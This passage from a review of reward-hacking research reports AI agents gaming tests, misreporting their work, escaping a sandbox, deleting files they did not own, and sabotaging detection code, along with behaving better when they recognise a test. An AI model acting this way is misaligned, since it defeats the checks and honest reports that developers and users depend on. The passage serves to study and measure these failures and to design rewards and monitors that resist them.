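Rates of reward hacking varied greatly with the task. According to Luo and colleagues, METR found reward hacking in 30.4% of o3's research-engineering runs but in only 0.7% of its runs on a broader set of software tasks. They suggest that o3 may have cheated more on the research tasks because it could see the scoring function.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, avoided the problem of detecting cheating by planting an opportunity to cheat. They took 89 tasks that an agent carries out in a computer terminal and added a folder containing each task's solution and tests. Software recorded every time an agent opened these files. The benchmark doesn't record other forms of cheating, so its rates are a lower bound on total cheating.

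The researchers tested five agents in 2,225 runs, with the original instruction and with four added warnings. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Addition to the instruction | Runs in which it opened the planted files |
|---|---|
| None | 34.5% |
| The task may have an unintended solution; avoid it | 15.9% |
| The task may contain an information leak; avoid using it | 5.7% |
| Do not open files with solutions or tests | 0% |
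| Do not read this particular folder | 0% |

The general warning is the most realistic of the four, since designers can't name a gap they don't know about. It reduced cheating for most agents but didn't stop it. The cheating rate fell from 44.9% to 25.0% for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, but rose from 47.7% to 59.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro still opened the folder in 16.3% of runs when the instruction expressly forbade it.

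The figures for runs without a warning are harder to interpret. A note in the folder identified its contents as reference solutions and test files but did not prohibit access. In one run, Claude Opus 5 used a file from the folder, reported this, and offered to redo the work without it. A user might regard that as reasonable initiative, but opening the folder is harder to defend when the instruction contains a warning.

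The added warnings also left gaps, and some agents followed the wording but missed the purpose. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents, but its reasoning included the idea that it might still be allowed to run the files. Claude Opus 5, warned about a leak, consulted the reference solution on the grounds that learning the intended method was different from taking the answer.

With the general warning in place, agents cheated more on tasks that took longer. In half of the runs with cheating, the agent first cheated in the first quarter of the run. This suggests that many agents used the files because they found them early rather than because honest attempts had failed.

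Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models on two other benchmarks. On one, where the tests contradicted the instruction and an agent could pass only by special-casing them, the models cheated on 78–100% of tasks. On the other, they cheated on at most 2%. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most on the planted files and least on the contradictory tests. A model's rate of reward hacking therefore depends on the kind of environment, and a ranking from one test may not hold in another.

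*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With the ordinary instruction, the models passed 41.5% of tasks, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they solved 26.1% legitimately. A detailed list of prohibited acts and a threat of automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and the prompts increased cheating in four. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test infrastructure.

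Earlier audits of similar tasks had reported much less cheating, including one that found it in 0.3% of logs. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model the institute tested for cheating attempted it, which supports the higher estimates in one respect. Unlike Claude Opus 5 in the run above, the models did not reliably report what they had done.

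### What else a model learns from rewarded cheating

A parser rewarded for a spurious program learns the wrong meaning for a few words. Rewarding a language model for cheating may change more than how it handles tests, because the model was pretrained on a lot of text about cheating, including how people judge it and what else cheats tend to do.

Anthropic tested this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through further training on documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be exploited. In the main runs, they kept only problems that were hard for the model to solve without cheating, which made it learn to cheat sooner.

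The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour also worsened on tasks that didn't reward cheating. The tests included simple questions, agent scenarios, and realistic programming work. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about hiding bad intentions behind a cooperative answer. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Two released models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, showed no misalignment on the same tests.

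Standard safety training on conversational prompts made the model behave well in conversation but left much of its misbehaviour in agent tasks. More varied training prompts worked better.

In some training runs, the researchers added a line to the instruction that presented cheating as acceptable in these tasks. The model still cheated in over 99% of cases, but its misbehaviour on the other tests fell by 75–90%. The researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

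The reward and the cheating were the same in both versions, but the versions differed in whether the cheating went against the instruction. Under the ordinary prompt, the model earned its reward by cheating when it had reason to think this was unwanted, and it seems to have generalised from that. The permissive prompt allowed the cheating. Hindsight instruction Replay, described earlier, also changes the instruction to match the behaviour, but it does so after a failure, while Anthropic changed the prompt before the model acted.

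The experiment shows what can happen after a model learns to cheat, but not how often ordinary training teaches models to cheat, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and chose exploitable tasks. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI describes training Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on exploitable coding tasks. It tried single attempts, several attempts with feedback, and different mixtures of exploits. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

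Exploration could account for much of the difference. A cheat that the model never tries earns no reward, just like a correct program that a parser never samples. Helff and colleagues' trained model learned to list the examples without hints, but that shortcut is easy to find. Smaller models may avoid harder exploits because they can't find them, and this protection would weaken as models improve.

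Other studies also found that cheating can spread once a model has learned it. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* found that a model trained on examples of cheating with minor consequences also cheated more on tasks where the harm would be serious. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, mentions August 2026 research by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

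Cheating can also spread between agents without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. They had been told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which may have encouraged them to cheat.

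When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

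In July 2026, something similar happened outside a controlled experiment. According to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity benchmark exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the scorer. Agents in the benchmark also escaped their sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

### A sharp fall in the newest models

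Luo and colleagues compared successive models on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software repairs, and found that for a time newer models cheated more. They counted only tasks that the compared models had passed.

| Model | Tasks | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
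| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Most of the rise and fall came from agents retrieving the official fix from a project's version history. Claude Fable 5 exploited 25 tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 had passed without a violation, and the reverse happened only once. The two newest models then almost stopped doing this.

The rates include only tasks that a model passed, so a task drops out of the count if the model stops cheating on it and then fails. This explains a small part of the fall. On the 36 tasks that Claude Fable 5.1 passed, Claude Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67%, compared with 11% for Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra passed only eight fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol but had 71 fewer tasks with violations, so it must have legitimately solved dozens of tasks that its predecessor had passed by cheating.

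Luo and colleagues don't credit the fall to better alignment, because access to the version history and the internet varied between sets of runs. The newer models may have had fewer opportunities to commit violations. The study also counts a task as violated if any passing attempt was a violation, so a model with more attempts per task would tend to have a higher rate. On Terminal-Bench, where violations were rarer, the rate rose from 1.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 3.0% for Fable 5.1.

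A second comparison appeared in December 2026. Cawley's news report *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) described the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models as far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The results come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and, according to Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete "ordinary tasks".

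Each model attempts 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

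| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest scores. The ranking near the top is uncertain, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but that uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between these models and the ones at the bottom. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

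Gray Swan compares released models on fixed scenarios, not versions of one model that differ only in their training or instructions, so the test doesn't separate the effects of training from those of prompting. A low score could reflect better rewards, added safety training or a better ability to recognise a test.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test in which Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, had an obvious opportunity to cheat and took it in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. With the same line, Claude Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

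The experiment took only a few days, and peralice calls the results tentative. Even without the added line, the model cheated less than its predecessor, so the results don't show that it behaves well only when watched. On a wider set of similar traps, it cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. Both models had scored the same on Gray Swan's test.

*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* (September 2026) raises a different doubt, about GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released the model less than two months after GPT-5.6 Sol and may have trained it in a similar way, so the company would have had to correct serious failures very quickly. This argument relies on guesses about OpenAI's training, and Gray Swan's later measurements are evidence against it. But those measurements are less conclusive because Astra might have recognised that it was being tested.

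A model that rarely takes planted shortcuts may still exploit tasks in subtler ways. Some of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions on peralice's benchmark looked honest until a closer reading showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. On a separate programming task with a flawed grader and no planted trap, it moved work outside the part the grader measured and tuned its program to the test cases. In peralice's judgement, it exploited weak graders about as much as Claude Opus 5.5 did.

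## Rewards that check more of the instruction, 2025 and 2026

When a model exploits a weak check, its developers can try to check more of what the instruction asks for. Researchers have tested this on instructions that combine a request, such as explaining a piece of code, with constraints on the form of the answer, such as a word limit. A script can count words or find a keyword exactly and with little compute, but it can't measure how good the answer is.

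### Meeting every constraint without answering

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, examine the usual reward for this kind of training. If vᵢ(y) is 1 when response y meets the i-th of n constraints and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = (1 / n) Σᵢ vᵢ(y).

The reward formula does not include the request. One instruction was to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. Before training, the model gave a sound explanation that met this constraint. After training, it answered only "config", which earns the same reward.

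Many constraints are easier to meet by writing less. If a model ends each sentence with an emoji 95% of the time, every sentence in a ten-sentence answer will meet that constraint only 60% of the time, compared with 95% for a one-sentence answer. Training with this reward cut one small model's average response from 485 tokens to 152.

Released models show a similar pattern. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of Olmo 3 models on IFBench, a benchmark that adds checkable constraints to ordinary requests. One model in each pair had learned from preferences between responses, and the other had then received further training through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In all three pairs, the further-trained model met more constraints, but language-model judges rated its responses worse. The reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the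 effect of the constraint reward.

In their controlled experiment, five model configurations were trained on constraint checks alone. Across them, the share of IFBench prompts whose constraints the models met rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while average response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

### Requiring a judgement of intent

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDecorator*, give the example of an instruction to write a blog title in double angle brackets, like <<title>>. A model can pass a script that looks for the brackets by returning "<<title>>" itself. Their method adds a separate check:

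1. The model writes a group of responses to an instruction.
2. Scripts check the measurable constraints, and a language-model judge checks requirements such as style.
3. The judge also works out what the user wanted and decides whether the response provides it.
4. The response earns 1 if it passes everything, and 0 otherwise.

Requiring every check to pass makes the reward sparser. Guo and colleagues therefore generated instructions by adding constraints, and kept those a model could satisfy some of the time. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way improved from 72.6% to 83.7% on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable constraints. When trained without the difficulty filter, it reached 79.1%.

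Guo and colleagues wrote "trip wires", instructions that tempt the model to use a known trick, along with code to detect it. The tricks include copying a placeholder, filling a list with dummy entries and repeating a character to reach a required length. The results never affect the reward, so training can't directly teach the model to avoid detection. The researchers report that the intent check reduced the rate of such tricks from 14.5% to 7.6%. With scripts alone, the rate peaked at 65.7%. A model trained without the intent check scored 90.0% on IFEval despite using tricks frequently, so a high score on that benchmark doesn't rule them out.

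The drawback is that a judge model has to read every response. A 7-billion-parameter judge also reduced the tricks, but the trained model's average on 12 general benchmarks fell from 67.0 to 64.7. With a 32-billion-parameter judge, the average stayed at about 67.

### Dividing the work between scripts and a judge

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) assigns each constraint to the checker best suited to it. Code checks length, format and keywords, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B judges everything else in one pass. Each checker returns 1 if the response meets all of its constraints and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of the two scores. A response that meets only the constraints checked by code earns 0.5, while IFDecorator would give the same response 0. Averaging makes the reward less sparse, but it also rewards responses that follow only part of the instruction.

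The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter model, in percent. CFBench covers a wider range of constraints than IFEval.

| Reward during training | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 68.4 | 63.0 |
| Scripts only | 74.7 | 59.0 |
| Judge for every constraint | 81.7 | 70.0 |
| Scripts and judge | 84.5 | 72.0 |

Training with scripts alone raised the model's score on checkable constraints but lowered its score on the broader test. Training with the judge alone made the reward rise fastest, but the final model was worse than the one trained with both scripts and the judge. Peng and colleagues suggest that the judge may be easier to fit or exploit.

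Judging 512 responses took about 180 seconds on eight GPUs, roughly 80% of each training step. A specially trained 7-billion-parameter judge took 120 seconds on one GPU, but the model trained with it scored 80.0% on IFEval instead of 84.5%.

The judge in this method considers only the listed constraints, so anything in the request that they don't cover has no effect on the reward. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes content requirements in the list. In one task, the model must write about the Ice Hockey World Championships under set headings. The history section must trace the event back to its first official tournament, use the word "tournament" three times and be in German. Each constraint applies only to its own section, so a German paragraph elsewhere doesn't increase the reward.

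Training on these tasks preserved performance on AdvancedIF, a separate benchmark with expert-written criteria, while training on script-checked constraints lowered it. The content checks depend on a judge that agreed only moderately with human annotations, with an F1 score of 0.73 (1 would be perfect agreement).

### Rewarding a plausible range of answers

Yoon and colleagues' own repair, CALIF, needs no judge. It starts from Bayes' rule. For a request x and constraints c, the best response y maximises

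log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x).

The scripts measure the first term, which is high when the response meets the constraints. The usual reward ignores the second term, which is high when the response is a likely answer to the request alone. A language model can estimate the second term because it assigns a probability to any text. For example, "config" is a very unlikely answer to a request for an explanation, so the second term is low.

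Rewarding that probability directly fails, because repetitive text is highly predictable. When Yoon and colleagues tried it on a small model, its responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. CALIF instead rewards a range:

1. Before training, the original model answers each request once with the constraints and once without them.
2. The same model computes the average log probability per token of both answers, given the request alone. These averages are ℓ₀ (with constraints) and ℓ₁ (without).
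3. During training, it computes the same average, ℓ, for every new response.
4. If ℓ is below ℓ₀, the response keeps its ordinary reward R. If ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, and R is above 0, the response earns R + 0.1. If ℓ is above ℓ₁, it earns 0.

Suppose ℓ₀ is −1.5 and ℓ₁ is −0.9, and three responses meet the constraints. A one-word answer with an average of −5 gets a reward of 1, a full explanation at −1.2 gets 1.1, and a repetitive one at −0.4 gets 0. Like the learned auxiliary reward of 2019, the bonus only ranks responses that already meet the constraints.

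Even a bonus of 0.1 can have a large effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight responses meet the constraints and four earn the bonus, the advantages are +1 and −1, as large as when half the group succeeds and half fails. This may be why bonuses from 0.001 to 1 all preserved quality.

| Average of five configurations | Constraints met | Quality (out of 10) |
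|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Scripts only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

CALIF kept less than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction, though some of the gain it lost came from answers like "config". A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model was a poor substitute. On the smallest model, a penalty large enough to preserve quality raised constraint satisfaction only from 22.2% before training to 23.0%, while CALIF reached 28.8% at the same quality.

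The extra computation is at most one pass per response through a model that training already keeps in memory. When a 30-billion-parameter judge replaced the likelihood range, responses were somewhat better but met fewer constraints in both models tested. The judge had an advantage on quality because it used the same scoring prompt as the evaluation.

CALIF assumes that the original model already answers the request well. A fluent but false answer can fall inside the range. If the original model ignores a difficult constraint, its two answers will be about equally likely, so the range will be narrow and a good answer that obeys the constraint may fall below it.

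### Scoring work in progress

All these rewards arrive when the response is finished. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use a language-model judge to provide a denser signal. A judge that gives whole-number marks often gives two attempts the same one, so they average over the probabilities it assigns to every possible mark g:

score = Σ p(g) × g.

The judge might give one attempt an 80% chance of a 5 and a 20% chance of a 4, and another attempt a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4. The most likely mark is 5 for both, but the averages are 4.8 and 4.6. For one pair of attempts at a database task, whole-number marks from 1 to 5 tied in 88 of 100 trials and favoured the correct attempt in the other 12. Averages on a 20-point scale never tied, but they favoured the correct attempt 77 times and the wrong one 23 times.

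In a simulated robot task with a ketchup bottle, the judge looks at ten frames from each rollout and estimates progress ρₜ, from 0 to 1. Training adds this to the task's own reward:

rₜ = rₜ(task) + λρₜ.

The robot needed about 1.8 times fewer environment steps to reach the same success rates, and finished at 76% instead of 69%. In mathematics, the judge compares the reasoning in a group of solutions and adds a score to the reward for correctness. This lets the model learn from groups in which every answer is wrong, but it reduced the number of training steps by a factor of only about 1.1. These reductions in steps don't include the judge's computation. In the robot experiment, the judge had 35 billion parameters and ran three times per rollout.

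The robot's reward adds the level of progress instead of the change in progress, so it is not potential-based shaping. With λ = 1 and no discounting, a robot that pauses for ten steps at a progress of 0.9 collects an extra 9. By default, Kwok and colleagues add the progress scores only to successful rollouts, so pausing forever earns nothing, but finishing slowly could still increase the reward. When every answer to a mathematics problem is wrong, the judge's ranking is the only signal about correctness, and GRPO's usual scaling would then give it full weight. Kwok and colleagues have not yet tested the reward on language-model agents that work over many turns.

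### Four verifiers for coding agents

Coding agents work over many turns, and their instructions leave more unsaid. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) studied four verifiers for these agents. The gains in the table come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the verifiers.

| Verifier | Task | Result | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, with a monitor of the agent's behaviour | Repairing software | Passes without a detected shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5% | Agents find new shortcuts |
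| Judge that operates the page in a browser | Building web pages | Human evaluation score rose from 78 to 84 | Visual polish is hard to measure |
| Users' replies | Everyday programming | SWE-bench Verified score rose from 54.2% to 59.8% | About three-quarters of replies are neutral |
| Agent that inspects and runs the code | Writing whole projects | Selected training data gave a score of 23.5, against 21.6 for the same amount of random data | The evaluator can excuse or repair faulty code |

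For software repair, the team removed later changes from each project's history, since they could contain the official fix, and blocked network access for tasks that didn't need it. Agents that searched the history or tampered with tests then passed less often than average. But in 4.3% of runs, agents retrieved the solution in other ways, and those runs passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall.

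The team therefore monitored the agent during training. The monitor compared each run's commands, network use and edits with a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original fix, and training penalised any matches. A model periodically reviewed recent runs and added new shortcuts to the list.

Passes that involved a detected shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6% of runs, while passes without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The overall pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so an ordinary benchmark score would have suggested that the repair made performance worse. However, the same monitor was used both in training and to classify the results, so any shortcut it missed was counted as a pass without one.

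The older web-page judge read the code and looked at screenshots, and models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. The new judge clicks through the page and scores a recording of what happens. With the new judge, code length stayed stable.

A judge that looks reliable overall can still be a poor source of rewards, because reinforcement learning depends on individual comparisons. The team's screenshot judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34–41% of individual comparisons.

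More detailed instructions for a judge help only up to a point. Early versions of the project evaluator approved code without running it, and some fixed bugs before grading. With better instructions, the evaluator picked the best of up to four projects 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%. A still longer list of rules lowered the rate to 59.6%.

The Qwen Team conclude that no fixed reward stays adequate as agents improve. Tests are easy to run and fairly hard to fool, but they check little of what the user wants. Language-model judges check more but are easier to exploit, and expert review is too slow to use at scale. The team also call reward hacking an inevitable result of sustained optimisation. This claim is stronger than Skalse and colleagues' theorem, which doesn't show that every training run will lead to reward hacking.

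### Judges that misread the instruction

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as

J = r + B + ε,

where r is the true quality, B is bias, such as a preference for long answers, and ε is random noise. Asking the judge several times and averaging reduces the noise but leaves the bias. If a policy can raise B more easily than r, training will increase B.

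Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this on medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Each question had a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and one judge supplied the training reward. Three stronger models not used in training graded the same answers. The researchers calculated how often all three rejected a criterion that the training judge had newly credited since the last checkpoint.

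The share in medicine rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes, though both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only one part of a two-part requirement, credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted a related topic in place of the required one.

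Better judging did not fix the rubrics, which rewarded saying too much, whereas constraint scripts had rewarded saying too little. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, while judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%. Training had made answers more complete but less concise and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and a stock disclaimer was enough to earn the credit for advising a patient to see a doctor.

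*Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes a rubric harder to exploit by randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step. This raised scores from a stronger judge by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another, and narrowed the gap between that judge's scores and the training judge's. The method can't add criteria that are missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts.

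### Evidence that a gap has closed

Mahmoud and colleagues' two comparisons can help test whether a repair closes a gap in what the reward checks or only moves it. The reward can't distinguish the two, because it rises either way, as does the score on any test that uses the same check. Regrading the answers with stronger judges and the same rubric reveals criteria that the training judge misread, and regrading them without the rubric reveals what the rubric left out. If the repair works, both scores should keep pace with the reward as training continues. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, they did not keep pace. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the reward was still near its highest level.

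IFDecorator's trip wires meet part of this standard because they stay outside the reward, but they detect only tricks the researchers anticipated. The evidence for CALIF is broader. On three benchmarks with other kinds of requirements, CALIF improved 40 of 45 scores, while training on scripts alone improved 14. On prompts where a model failed the constraints before training but met them afterwards, quality fell by 0.28 points with CALIF and by 2.05 with scripts alone. Most of these measurements still depend on language-model judges, which may share biases, so blind ratings by people would be stronger evidence.

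For coding agents, the equivalent test is to run the monitored and unmonitored models where the known shortcuts are unavailable, then have people or an independent model check the passing solutions for new shortcuts. A stronger model should also try to write solutions that satisfy the revised verifier but fail the request. Rajan's audit suggests that this attack needs to be repeated with each new generation of models.
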